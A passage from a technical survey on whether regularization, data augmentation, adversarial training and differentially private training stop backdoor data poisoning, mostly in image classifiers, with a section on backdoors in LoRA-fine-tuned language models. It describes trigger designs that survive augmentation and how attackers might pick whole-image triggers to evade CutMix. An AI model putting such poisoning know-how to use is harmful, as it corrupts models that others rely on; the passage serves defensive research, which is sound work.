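The attack can succeed even at a 50% share. In the model that outputs −1 for frogs and +1 for birds, with one clean feature separating the two, a dropout rate of δ = 0.5 shrinks the output for a frog to −0.5. A patched frog labelled "bird" has a target of +1, which is 1.5 higher, and the trigger closes half of that gap. The patched frog therefore scores −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25, which is classified as a bird. In general, it scores (1 − δ)², which is positive at every dropout rate below 1. If training runs long enough to reach the minimum, input dropout never blocks this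 trigger, however little poison there is.

The calculation also treats the trigger as a single input that dropout either removes or keeps, but dropout usually removes only some of the pixels in a patch. With nine equally weighted pixels and δ = 0.5, the noise partly averages out, and the model learns 90% of the backdoor instead of 50%.

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) gives the general form of this penalty. Dropout penalizes the square of each weight in proportion to the sum of its feature's squared values over the training data. For linear regression, this is equivalent to rescaling all features to the same overall size and then applying a ridge penalty.

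In logistic regression, the penalty has another factor, q(1 − q), where q is the model's predicted probability of one of the two classes. This factor is close to zero when the model is confident, so a rare feature can have a large weight with little penalty if the model makes confident predictions whenever the feature appears.

Wager and colleagues compared dropout with an ordinary squared penalty in logistic regression. Their simulated data had 50 useful features, each present in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless features that were always present. They used only 75 training examples, so each useful feature appeared in about three of them. On test examples that contained a useful feature, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with the squared penalty.

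Dropout can favour rare but informative features, which can help in tasks such as classifying documents by rare words. A backdoor trigger is also rare and informative, so the same property could help an attacker. However, dropout favours a rare feature only when that feature works together with the others to make the prediction confident. The rest of the image contradicts a dirty-label trigger but agrees with a clean-label one. Dropout might therefore favour clean-label triggers more, though this is an inference from the theory and not an experimental result.

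### Dropout in hidden layers

In deep networks, practitioners often apply dropout to hidden units rather than input pixels. The result 1 − δ need not hold in this case, because training determines how many hidden units respond to the trigger. If many units each contribute a small part of the response, randomly dropping some of them hardly changes the output. Training can therefore make dropout less disruptive by spreading the backdoor across many units, much as a nine-pixel patch spreads the trigger over nine pixels.

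*Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) describes earlier theoretical work showing that dropout in a network with one hidden layer leads to a penalty on the *nuclear norm*, the sum of a matrix's singular values. These values measure how strongly the matrix responds to inputs in different directions. In simple least-squares problems, such a penalty subtracts the same amount from every singular value, so weak directions disappear and strong ones remain. If a rare trigger forms a weak direction of its own, hidden-layer dropout could block it where input dropout would not. The penalty would affect a trigger less if it shared directions with ordinary features. The theory covers shallow networks, so the effect in deep ones remains uncertain.

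### Label smoothing and label noise

Weight decay and dropout act on the weights and on the values passing through the network. *Label smoothing* changes the labels. A normal label gives a probability of 1 to one class and 0 to all the others. Smoothing with a factor α mixes this label y with an equal probability for each of the C classes:

smoothed label = (1 − α) y + α / C

With ten classes and α = 0.1, a patched frog labelled "bird" has a target of 0.91 for "bird" and 0.01 for each other class. Smoothing weakens the link between the trigger and the target class in two ways. First, when the network gives every class a probability of 0.1, the gradient on the "bird" score has magnitude 0.81, compared with 0.9 for a normal label. Second, smoothing limits how far training pushes the "bird" score above the others. The loss is lowest when the gap is ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, whereas with normal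 labels it keeps falling as the gap grows.

But smoothing also makes the pull towards "frog" 10% weaker for a frog without the patch, and puts the same limit on its "frog" score. The attacker only needs "bird" to get the highest score, so there is little reason to expect smoothing to stop the attack.

*Label noise* has the same effect on average as label smoothing. If a trainer replaces a fraction α of the labels with classes drawn at random, the expected label is exactly the smoothed one. With α = 0.1 and 75 poisoned images, about 7 lose the label "bird" and the other 68 keep it. The attacker could compensate by poisoning about 82 images instead. Unlike smoothing, noise that is drawn once and kept throughout training also gives the network thousands of wrong labels to memorize.

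Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, tested label smoothing on Imagenette with ResNet-152, a large image network. They poisoned 10% of the images with false labels, using two triggers: a 9-by-9 checkerboard in the corner (BadNets) and a faint noise pattern over the whole image (Blended). They also tried a negative smoothing factor α, which gives the labelled class a target above 1 and every other class a target below 0.

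| Smoothing factor α | BadNets attack success | Clean accuracy | Blended attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.64% | 80.59% | 98.25% | 80.41% |
| 0 | 100.0% | 81.17% | 95.48% | 80.31% |
| −0.05 | 100.0% | 14.62% | 48.05% | 72.76% |

Ordinary label smoothing barely changed attack success, which was slightly lower for one trigger and slightly higher for the other. But both attacks were already close to their maximum success at a poisoning rate of 10%, so the test could not have detected a modest change in the resistance point.

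Negative label smoothing halved the success rate of the Blended attack but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. With the checkerboard trigger, clean accuracy fell to 14.62%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The attack succeeded 100% of the time in that run, probably because the model assigned almost every image to the target class, with or without the trigger. Training that can collapse in this way is a poor defence, and instability may also partly explain the Blended attack's lower success rate.

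Label smoothing can also weaken privacy. Struppek and colleagues mainly studied model inversion, in which an attacker uses a trained face-recognition model to reconstruct what people in its training data look like. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, smoothing with α = 0.1 raised the attack's success rate from 81.8% to 92.9%. A trainer who adopted smoothing to resist backdoors would gain little and make the faces easier to recover.

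### Regularizing the hidden representation

Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) made a broader comparison in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*. They tested methods that constrain either the class scores or the final hidden layer, where the network represents each image as a list of features. They did not vary weight decay or dropout.

The first experiments measured how much attack success varied without these methods. Three pretrained networks, ResNet-50, the larger NasNet and its small version NasNet-Mobile, were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and on Flowers, a set of 4,242 photographs of five kinds of flower. The triggers were a black square in a fixed position, the same square in a random position, a faint sine wave across the image, and a "low-variance" pattern built from directions in which the training images hardly vary. Triggered images from other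 classes replaced 10% of the target class, which poisoned about 2% of the Flowers training set and about 1% of CIFAR-10.

| Data and network | Fixed square | Random square | Sine wave | Low-variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, ResNet-50 | 75% | 64% | 24% | 26% |
| Flowers, NasNet | 65% | 58% | 18% | 6% |
| Flowers, NasNet-Mobile | 33% | 15% | 14% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 74% | 61% | 90% | 55% |
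| CIFAR-10, NasNet | 74% | 53% | 63% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, NasNet-Mobile | 67% | 43% | 79% | 16% |

These results only partly fit the idea that larger networks are more vulnerable. NasNet-Mobile was the most resistant network on Flowers, but on CIFAR-10 the sine wave worked better on it than on the full NasNet. ResNet-50 was at least as vulnerable as NasNet to every trigger but much less accurate on CIFAR-10, at roughly 74% compared with 93%, so higher accuracy did not consistently accompany greater vulnerability.

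With the same number of poisoned images, the attack worked better when they came from all the other classes than when they came from one. For NasNet on CIFAR-10 with the sine wave trigger, attack success was 73% with images from all the other classes and 27% with images from one. Truong and colleagues suggest that the network learns the trigger better when it appears in images from many classes that are all given the same label.

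For the regularization tests, they used ResNet-50, the Flowers data and the fixed black square. They trained 50 models with each of four methods and 50 without any, covering every target class. The four methods were:

- *Logit squeezing*, which penalizes large class scores and so limits the network's confidence, somewhat as label smoothing does.
- *Manifold mixup*, which averages the hidden features of two images and trains the network on the same average of their labels. (The next section covers mixing the images themselves.)
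- *Contrastive loss*, which pulls the features of images with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart.
- *Soft nearest neighbours loss*, which depends on how likely images of the same or different classes are to be close neighbours in the hidden layer.

Without regularization, average attack success was 82%. The soft nearest neighbours loss reduced it to 51%, though its results varied much more from run to run than those of the other methods. Contrastive loss and logit squeezing reduced it less. All three slightly lowered clean accuracy. Manifold mixup left clean accuracy unchanged but did not reduce attack success as much. Truong and colleagues conclude that regularization usually reduces attack success, but that some forms have no effect or even raise it slightly.

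It isn't clear why the successful methods worked. Contrastive loss pulls a patched tulip labelled "rose" towards the real roses, which is what the attacker wants, yet average attack success fell. The printed formula for the soft nearest neighbours loss rewards closeness between images of different classes, the opposite of its usual form. If that is not a misprint, this loss, the most effective method, moved the classes closer together, while contrastive loss separated them. Attack success of 51% is still high when only about 2% of the images were poisoned.

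### Language models

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated the effect of weight decay or dropout on how readily a language model acquires a backdoor. The closest work concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources. LoRA keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of numbers that define an update to them. This restricts what fine-tuning can change, so one might expect it to act as regularization.

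*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on poisoned data and varies the size of the update and its random starting values. In its tests on generative language models with 2% of the training data poisoned, three attacks succeeded 85% to 89% of the time with LoRA, so restricting the update did not by itself prevent the models from learning the trigger.

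Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, do use dropout, but for removal. They start with a language model that already contains a backdoor and fine-tune it with LoRA on clean data. Ordinary LoRA often leaves the backdoor in place. In a simplified linear model, they prove that the update overrides the trigger once its scale exceeds

(ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the pretrained weights and of the update, ρ_bd measures the strength of the backdoor, and ρ_eff measures how much more the update supports the correct label than it responds to the trigger. In practice, σ_Δ is far smaller than σ_pre, so ordinary LoRA rarely reaches the threshold.

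RoRA applies dropout to the pretrained weights during fine-tuning. Because parts of the old model are missing at each step, the update has to learn more of the clean task, which raises ρ_eff and lowers the threshold. Dropout can help at this stage because the backdoor is in the weights being dropped, whereas dropout during poisoning disrupts the trigger and the ordinary features alike. RoRA also penalizes overlap between the update and the old weights and enlarges the update after training, so its lower attack success does not measure the effect of dropout alone.

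## Data augmentation, mixup and CutMix

*Data augmentation*, unlike the methods in the previous section, changes the training images. The trainer randomly alters each image every time it is used, so the network rarely gets exactly the same picture twice. Trainers do this to improve accuracy on new images, but the changes also affect any trigger in the picture.

### Flips and crops

The simplest augmentations are flips and crops. A horizontal flip mirrors the image. A random crop adds a border, usually 4 pixels wide on CIFAR-10, then cuts out a window of the original size. This shifts the image by up to 4 pixels in each direction.

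Random cropping and flipping often damage a trigger in the corner of an image. By this report's count, a 3-by-3 patch exactly in the corner stays whole in 25 of the 81 possible crops (31%) and disappears completely in 32 (40%). Flipping moves the patch to the opposite corner in half of the images.

Backdoor attacks usually still work when the training data is augmented. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with random crops and flips. Adding a 3-by-3 checkerboard and false labels to 1% of the images still gave an attack success rate of 100%. They did not train without augmentation for comparison, so crops and flips may still raise the resistance point.

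An attacker can also choose a trigger that survives augmentation. When Gao and colleagues used the clean-label attack from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry), they put a patch in all four corners so that a flipped image would still have one in each. *A Robust Attack* (2025) proposes a trigger designed to survive random combinations of augmentations. The attack's success rate stayed close to 100%, while three older attacks remained below 60% for much of training. The new attack was much less stable on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST's handwritten digits, so even a trigger built for augmentation can lose some of its effect.

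### Cutout, mixup, CutMix and MaxUp

Stronger augmentations hide or combine parts of images. *Cutout* blacks out a random rectangle and leaves the label unchanged.

*Mixup* averages two training images, a and b, pixel by pixel, and averages their labels in the same proportion:

image = λ xₐ + (1 − λ) x_b

label = λ yₐ + (1 − λ) y_b

Here λ, drawn at random between 0 and 1, is the share of image a in the blend. (In earlier sections, λ was the strength of a penalty.) A blend of 70% frog and 30% truck is labeled 70% "frog" and 30% "truck". Manifold mixup, covered in the previous section, does the same with hidden features.

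*CutMix* cuts a rectangle out of image b, the donor, and pastes it onto image a, the base, at the same position:

image = M ⊙ xₐ + (1 − M) ⊙ x_b

label = λ yₐ + (1 − λ) y_b

The mask M is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The rectangle covers a fraction 1 − λ of the image, so each label's weight is the fraction of the mixed image that its source image fills.

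*MaxUp* makes several augmented versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

### The CutMix experiments

In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested mixup and CutMix against a simple clean-label backdoor. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after adding 4-by-4 patches to images in a randomly chosen target class, leaving the labels correct. They then pasted the patch onto test images from another class and counted how many the network assigned to the target class.

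One version of the attack patched all 5,000 training images in the target class. The other patched 500 of them, which is 10% of the class and 1% of the whole training set.

Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, repeated the tests and averaged the results over twenty runs, compared with four for the 2020 figures.

| Training | Attack success, all patched (2020) | Attack success, all patched (2021) | Attack success, 10% patched (2020) | Attack success, 10% patched (2021) |
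|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 100% | 98.3% | 57% | 45.6% |
| Mixup | 100% | 99.8% | 42% | 23.9% |
| CutMix | 36% | 14.1% | 23% | 7.0% |

CutMix greatly reduced attack success in both versions. Mixup helped only when most of the target class was unpatched. Four runs were probably too few for a precise estimate, since the same test gave both 36% and 14.1%, but the methods ranked in the same order in both studies.

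The clean accuracy figures need more care:

| Training | Clean accuracy, all patched (2020) | Clean accuracy, all patched (2021) | Clean accuracy, 10% patched (2020) | Clean accuracy, 10% patched (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 85% | 85.0% | 94% | 94.3% |
| Mixup | 85% | 85.3% | 95% | 94.4% |
| CutMix | 94% | 94.2% | 95% | 95.1% |

According to the 2020 paper's abstract, CutMix mitigates the attack while raising accuracy by 9%; the baseline for that gain is a model that the poison had already damaged. When every training image of a bird has a patch, the network can identify birds by the patch alone, and it fails on test images of birds without the patch. Each class makes up 10% of the test images, so a loss of 9 or 10 points means the network misclassified almost the entire target class. CutMix restored accuracy on that class. When only 10% of the class was patched, the poison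 did little damage, and CutMix improved accuracy by about 1 point.

The full-class attack is also unrealistic. The attacker would have to control every training example of a class, and an owner who checked each class's accuracy would notice the failure at once.

*DP-InstaHide* also tested two subtler attacks: the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, which uses distorted images, and a hidden-trigger attack. In the hidden-trigger attack, the attacker alters the poisoned images slightly, without adding a visible trigger, so that a network's internal features for them resemble those of images with the trigger. The attacker reveals the trigger only at test time.

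| Attack | No mixing | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label with distortions | 65% | 25% | 15% |
| Hidden trigger | 60% | 20% | 10% |

Both augmentations worked well here, while two methods that try to filter out poisoned images left attack success between 45% and 65%. These figures are averages over 20 trials, and all are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with scoring each trial as a success or a failure. If so, mixup and CutMix differ by only two trials per attack.

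The same study adds random noise to mixup to obtain a formal privacy guarantee, which the next section covers.

### Does CutMix work by cutting up the patch?

The 2020 paper suggests that CutMix succeeds partly because it may cut patches apart. *DP-InstaHide* instead emphasizes that CutMix often produces mixtures that contain part of a target-class image without its patch. This report's own calculation helps separate these two effects.

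Suppose that in each epoch every image serves once as the base and once as the donor. Take one trigger pixel near the centre of a poisoned image. When the image is the base, the pixel remains visible with probability λ, and the target label has weight λ. When the image is the donor, the pixel is inside the pasted rectangle with probability 1 − λ, and the target label has weight 1 − λ. On average, the pixel therefore appears once per epoch, exactly as often as without CutMix. Its average label weight is

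λ² + (1 − λ)²

which averages 2/3 when λ is uniform between 0 and 1. CutMix doesn't reduce how often the pixel appears. It only dilutes the label.

A whole patch is less likely to survive intact than a single pixel because the edge of the CutMix rectangle can cut through it. The next table shows what happens to a 4-by-4 patch at the centre of a CIFAR-10 image in the two mixtures that include the image each epoch.

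| What remains of the patch | Times per epoch | Average weight on the target label |
|---|---|---|
| The whole patch | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Part of the patch | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.28 |

With CutMix, the whole patch appears 70% as often as in normal training, with 72% of the label. Multiplying the two gives about half the normal effect, even if the network learns nothing from partial patches. If cutting the patch and diluting the label were all that mattered, an attacker could compensate by roughly doubling the amount of poisoned data.

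The experiments show a much larger effect. CutMix lowered the attack's success rate more than removing 90% of the patched images did. In the 2020 study, the attack succeeded 36% of the time with 5,000 patched images and CutMix, and 57% of the time with 500 patched images and no CutMix. In the 2021 study, the corresponding rates were 14.1% and 45.6%.

There is a better explanation, based on the last row of the table. When every bird has a patch, normal training includes no birds without one. CutMix produces about 3,500 patch-free mixtures in every epoch, all labelled partly "bird". The network can't predict those labels from the patch, so it has to learn what birds look like. Once it recognises birds, it gains little from learning a clean-label patch, because the patched images are easy to classify without it. The recovery in clean accuracy from 85% to 94% fits this account.

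Mixup has no such effect. A blend that is 30% patched bird contains the patch at 30% strength and has a label that is 30% "bird". The trigger and the label weaken in proportion, so the association between them remains, and a bird never appears without its patch. This matches the mixup results for the full-class attack, where attack success stayed at about 100% and clean accuracy at about 85%.

The ridge example leads to the same conclusion. With uniform λ, mixup multiplies the strength of a rare trigger by 2/3, and it does the same to any clean feature that varies independently between images. This is equivalent to making the penalty 1.5 times as strong, and it does not single out the trigger.

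The hidden-trigger result is further evidence that cutting up the patch doesn't fully explain CutMix's effect, since those training images contain no patch. CutMix may instead break up the slight distortions the attack uses, or it may make the network's features differ from the ones the attacker relied on.

### Where the protection may fail

This explanation implies that CutMix should work less well against dirty-label poison. Suppose the attacker adds the trigger patch to an image of a frog and labels it "bird". A piece of this image without the patch shows part of a frog with a label that is partly "bird", which conflicts with thousands of correctly labelled frogs. CutMix makes the patch appear less often and with less weight, but the patch is still the only feature that predicts the false label.

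In the journal version of their paper, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that both mixup and CutMix weakened a clean-label patch attack, but that the results were "far from satisfactory" against attacks that used false labels. The success that Borgnia and colleagues report may therefore not extend to cases like the patched frogs labelled "bird" at the start of this report.

CutMix is probably also weak against triggers that cover the whole image. If the trigger is a faint pattern spread over every pixel, a piece covering 30% of the image contains about 30% of the trigger and contributes 30% of the label. CutMix then behaves much like mixup, because the trigger and label shrink together. It also can't produce trigger-free pieces of a poisoned bird, because every part of the image contains the trigger. This is a prediction, since neither Borgnia and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues tested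 CutMix against such a pattern.

An attacker who expects CutMix could therefore choose a whole-image trigger. Borgnia and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, but only for *targeted poisoning*, which makes the model misclassify one chosen test image and uses no trigger. In these tests, the attacker prepared the poison on networks trained with the same augmentation as the victim.

| Augmentation | Success of the basic attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
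|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |

Most of the augmentations lost much of their benefit when the attacker planned for them. The augmentation that worked best against patches was a poor defence against the basic targeted attack. These figures are a reason to distrust tests in which the attacker ignores the trainer's choices, though they don't show how a backdoor attacker would fare against CutMix. The most resistant option, MaxUp with cutout, lowered clean accuracy by 6 points.

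Some trainers now enlarge their data with an image generator that makes variations of existing pictures. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) found that this weakened most existing clean-label attacks, and the success rate of one, COMBAT, fell by 14.84%. However, an attack designed for the generator succeeded almost 100% of the time on versions of CIFAR-10 and CelebA, though only 39.91% of the time on a 196-class car dataset. Its success rate was still above 70% in most cases when the attacker prepared the poison with a different classifier from the one the victim trained.

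Trainers can also use augmentation to deliberately break the link between a trigger and its label. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) describes a defence for training on both labelled and unlabelled images. The trainer adds trigger-like patterns to images of all classes, so the patterns no longer predict any one class, unlike CutMix, which carries part of the target label along with the trigger. The defence also mixes labelled images with confidently classified unlabelled ones. But its other two components had already reduced attack success from 90% to 1%, so it is hard to judge how much these augmentations contribute.

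No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the original CutMix test on images, text or audio. The results for images may not carry over to text, where a trigger can be a single word and a short passage has no equivalent of the rectangle that CutMix pastes.

### Why CutMix might help a trigger

In theory, CutMix might instead make a trigger easier to learn. Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, prove that CutMix helps a small network learn rare features, and a trigger is a rare feature.

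Each artificial image consists of patches. One contains a feature that indicates the class, another contains strong noise, and the rest contain weak noise. The features may be common, rare or extremely rare. A two-layer network learns from a limited number of these images.

In normal training, the network learns the common features first. It then fits the remaining images by memorising their strong noise, which is quicker than learning the rare features. The gradients from those images then become small, so the network doesn't learn the rare features. It does no better than chance on new images with these features.

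Cutout sometimes removes the strong noise and leaves the feature, which allows the network to learn rare features. It can't remove all the patches of weak noise, so the network still doesn't learn extremely rare features. With CutMix, the network learns common, rare and extremely rare features. In one simulation, these appeared in 80%, 15% and 5% of the images, respectively. Putting these frequencies into the theorems gives test accuracies of about 90% for normal training, 97.5% for cutout and almost 100% for CutMix.

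The proof also suggests why a learned trigger might do little harm. At the minimum of the CutMix loss, every patch of a training image contributes equally to the network's output, however rare or strong its content is, because the labels depend on area. If this result carried over to photographs, a network could learn a small trigger and still give it no more influence than any other patch of that size, so a frog that fills most of the picture would outweigh it.

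That is this report's inference, and the theory's setting differs greatly from a real attack. Oh and Yun do not consider poisoned data, and each of their images contains exactly one useful feature, whereas a bird image with a trigger patch contains both the bird and the patch. Their network has only one neuron for each of two classes. They also warn that CutMix learns the noise in the training images along with the features, which could reduce accuracy in practice. The theory shows that learning rare features and resisting small triggers can be compatible, but it does not prove that CutMix achieves both.

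### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a more expensive form of augmentation. For each image x with label y, the trainer searches for the small change that most increases the loss, and then trains on the changed image x′ with its original label. The objective is

minimize over w: Σ max L(f(x′), y), with x′ close to x

where w stands for the network's weights. The usual rule is that no pixel may change by more than a budget ε, such as 8 of the 255 brightness levels. MaxUp picks the worst of several random changes, but adversarial training uses gradients to find a worse one. Its purpose is to protect the finished model against *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake.

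Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, added a clean-label patch to images from the target class and compared normal with adversarial training. They found that models trained to ignore small changes still learned this small trigger.

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 99.1% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 67.2% |
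| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 90% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Normal | 72.4% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 65.4% |

A less accurate model's ordinary mistakes could not explain a success rate of 99.9%, because they would be spread over many classes. The effect also persisted when Weng and colleagues cut the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 from 5% to 1%. Attack success was then 15.2% with normal training and 88.9% with adversarial training. With a single-pixel trigger at the original 5% rate, the figures were 31.1% and 69.8%.

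The poisoning rates are unclear. Weng and colleagues say they poisoned 5% of the training examples, all from the target class. On ImageNet, the 5% can't refer to the whole data set, because each of the 1,000 classes contains only about 0.1% of the images. It may refer to the target class alone. The ambiguity doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of training, but it makes the poison counts hard to compare with those in other studies.

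Weng and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on features, such as a high-contrast patch, that survive small changes. If the trainer can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, it can't turn a black pixel white. But it does disturb the subtle textures that would otherwise help identify the class. The distortions in Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack have a similar effect, so adversarial training may reduce the attacker's need for them.

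This explanation is incomplete. Weng and colleagues also tried a trigger that removed only the blue from a small region, which they regard as a less robust feature. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 still rose from 33.5% to 72.4%.

The paper's NeurIPS (2020) meta-review makes a narrower claim, that robust models rely on different features and therefore tend to learn triggers consistent with the image's class. This claim covers clean-label poisoning but doesn't address poisoned images with false labels.

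*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) also supports this caution. It tested an X-shaped trigger on MNIST. At every nonzero amount of poison, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with normal training but at most 5% of the time with adversarial training. Training error under adversarial training rose from 2% to 33% as the poison increased, which suggests that the network did not fit most of the poisoned images. Clean-label poisoned images would be easier to fit, since their ordinary features agree with their labels.

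### The type of change matters

Gao and colleagues argue that Weng and colleagues tested too few kinds of adversarial training. When Gao's group used the usual pixel-by-pixel changes against clean-label patches on CIFAR-10, attack success also rose with the limit on these changes, reaching 100% at 12 brightness levels. At 16 levels, attack success fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

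*Spatial* adversarial training was much more effective against patches. It moves pixels around instead of changing their brightness, which distorts the patch itself. Against a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended over the whole image, the pixel-by-pixel method worked better. Gao and colleagues compared both with random changes that reduced clean accuracy by a similar amount:

| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
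|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 patch | Normal | 94.82% | 100% |
| 3-by-3 patch | Random spatial changes | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| 3-by-3 patch | Spatial adversarial | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Blended picture | Normal | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended picture | Random pixel noise | 86.92% | 56.86% |
| Blended picture | Pixel-by-pixel adversarial | 87.17% | 4.56% |

Random changes gave some protection, but adversarial changes gave much more for the same loss of accuracy. Most of that benefit disappears if the type of adversarial training doesn't suit the attack. With spatial training, the blended attack still succeeded about 80% of the time, and pixel-by-pixel training can make a clean-label patch attack more effective. In the journal version, spatial training with a larger budget also stopped most dirty-label patch attacks, but not when the attacker poisoned 10% of the data.

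A trainer who doesn't know the trigger could combine both types. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced average attack success from 97.24% to 2.44% and clean accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, average attack success fell from 97.85% to 5.46%, but clean accuracy fell from 75.89% to 56.18%. Few trainers would accept such a loss of accuracy only to prevent backdoors.

Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker optimizes the poison against a network undergoing adversarial training. It succeeded less than 3% of the time against the pixel-by-pixel method. But its strongest version succeeded only 48.68% of the time against normal training, so the attack was already weak without the defense. They think the optimization problem may have been too hard to solve well, and a better method might succeed.

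Later work has not settled the matter. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reviews several studies and concludes that robustness to some adversarial attacks may increase vulnerability to backdoors. Models can also respond to trigger-like patterns that no attacker planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched for such patterns in adversarially trained ImageNet models. One search method found a pattern that worked 20% of the time on a model trained with a budget of 1, and another found one that worked 60% of the time on a model trained with a budget of 3. Because these patterns come from ordinary data, the results don't measure how easily a model learns a planted trigger. They do show that stronger adversarial training doesn't reliably prevent a model from responding to small patterns.

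## Gradient clipping, noise and differentially private training

Differentially private training limits how much any one image can change the network, whereas augmentation changes the images themselves. Trainers use it on sensitive data, such as medical records, so that the finished model reveals little about any one person. It might also resist backdoors, because if a single example has little influence on the model, a few poisoned examples should have little influence too.

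### What differential privacy guarantees

Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Differential privacy compares the models that a training procedure M could produce from two data sets, D and D′, that differ in one example. The procedure is *(ε, δ)-differentially private* if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ

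A smaller ε means stronger privacy. (The previous section used ε for the limit on pixel changes.) When ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one example can make any outcome at most 1.1 times as likely. The factor is 2.7 when ε = 1 and almost 3,000 when ε = 8. The number δ, typically 0.00001, allows for small violations of this limit. Researchers call the guarantee *pure* when δ is zero.

S can be the set of all models with a certain property, such as classifying a particular image of a frog with a trigger patch as a bird. The guarantee therefore applies to backdoors, although its inventors designed it for privacy.

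### A step of DP-SGD

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is *differentially private stochastic gradient descent* (DP-SGD). Ordinary training averages the gradients in a batch and moves the weights accordingly. DP-SGD changes each step:

1. Draw a random batch of b examples and compute a separate gradient g for each one.
2. Multiply each gradient by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its length, or norm. This *clips* any gradient longer than C to length C, without changing its direction.
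3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide the result by b, multiply it by the learning rate and subtract it from the weights.

C is the *clipping norm* and σ is the *noise multiplier*. Clipping alone gives no formal privacy, and neither does noise alone, because a single very long gradient could stand out from the noise.

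The value of ε depends on the number of steps, the share of the data in each batch and σ, but not on C, because the noise grows in proportion to C. Two training recipes with the same ε can therefore have different values of C, and so quite different effects on poisoned examples.

### How clipping limits poisoned examples

Suppose a batch contains 99 clean images, whose gradients each have length 0.5, and one poisoned image, whose gradient has length 10. If all the gradients point the same way, the poisoned image supplies 10/59.5, or about 17%, of the update. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of 0.5 shortens the poisoned one and leaves the clean ones unchanged. The poisoned image then supplies 1% of the update, the same as its share of the batch.

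Real gradients point in many directions. If the 99 clean gradients had random directions, they would mostly cancel, and their sum would be about 0.5 × √99, or 5, in length. The clipped poisoned gradient would be a tenth as long.

Clipping limits how much each poisoned image can change the weights, but images that share a trigger and a label tend to change them in the same direction, so their effects can still add up. For example, a batch of 1,000 might contain ten such images, with every gradient at length 0.5 after clipping. The ten poisoned gradients add up to a length of 5 if they are fully aligned, while the 990 clean gradients add up to about 16 if their directions are random.

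### How noise limits poisoned examples

The noise is different at every step, so it partly averages out, whereas a consistent pull adds up. Suppose every poisoned gradient has length C and points in the same direction. After training has used poisoned images n times, their total pull is nC. Over T steps, the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of σC√T. The ratio of the pull to the noise is

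n / (σ√T)

In the training run by Tsipras and colleagues, 75 poisoned images would be used a total of 7,500 times over 100 epochs, or 100,000 steps. The ratio of the poison's pull to the noise would be about 24/σ, where σ is the noise multiplier, so with a multiplier of 1 the pull would be about 24 times as large as the noise. In practice the pull would be smaller, because the poisoned gradients shrink once the network has learned the trigger.

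A clean feature that appears in every image and affects the gradient just as consistently would have a ratio of about 16,000/σ. The noise therefore hides rare patterns much more than common ones, as the ridge penalty did. It hides rare but useful features as well as rare triggers, so private training tends to reduce accuracy more on small groups of examples, which a later section covers.

### A guarantee that weakens with each poisoned example

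In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) derive a limit on poisoning from the privacy definition. They assign each trained model a cost, which measures how far it is from what the attacker wants. J is the expected cost over all the random choices in training. If the cost is never negative and training has pure ε-differential privacy, changing k examples gives

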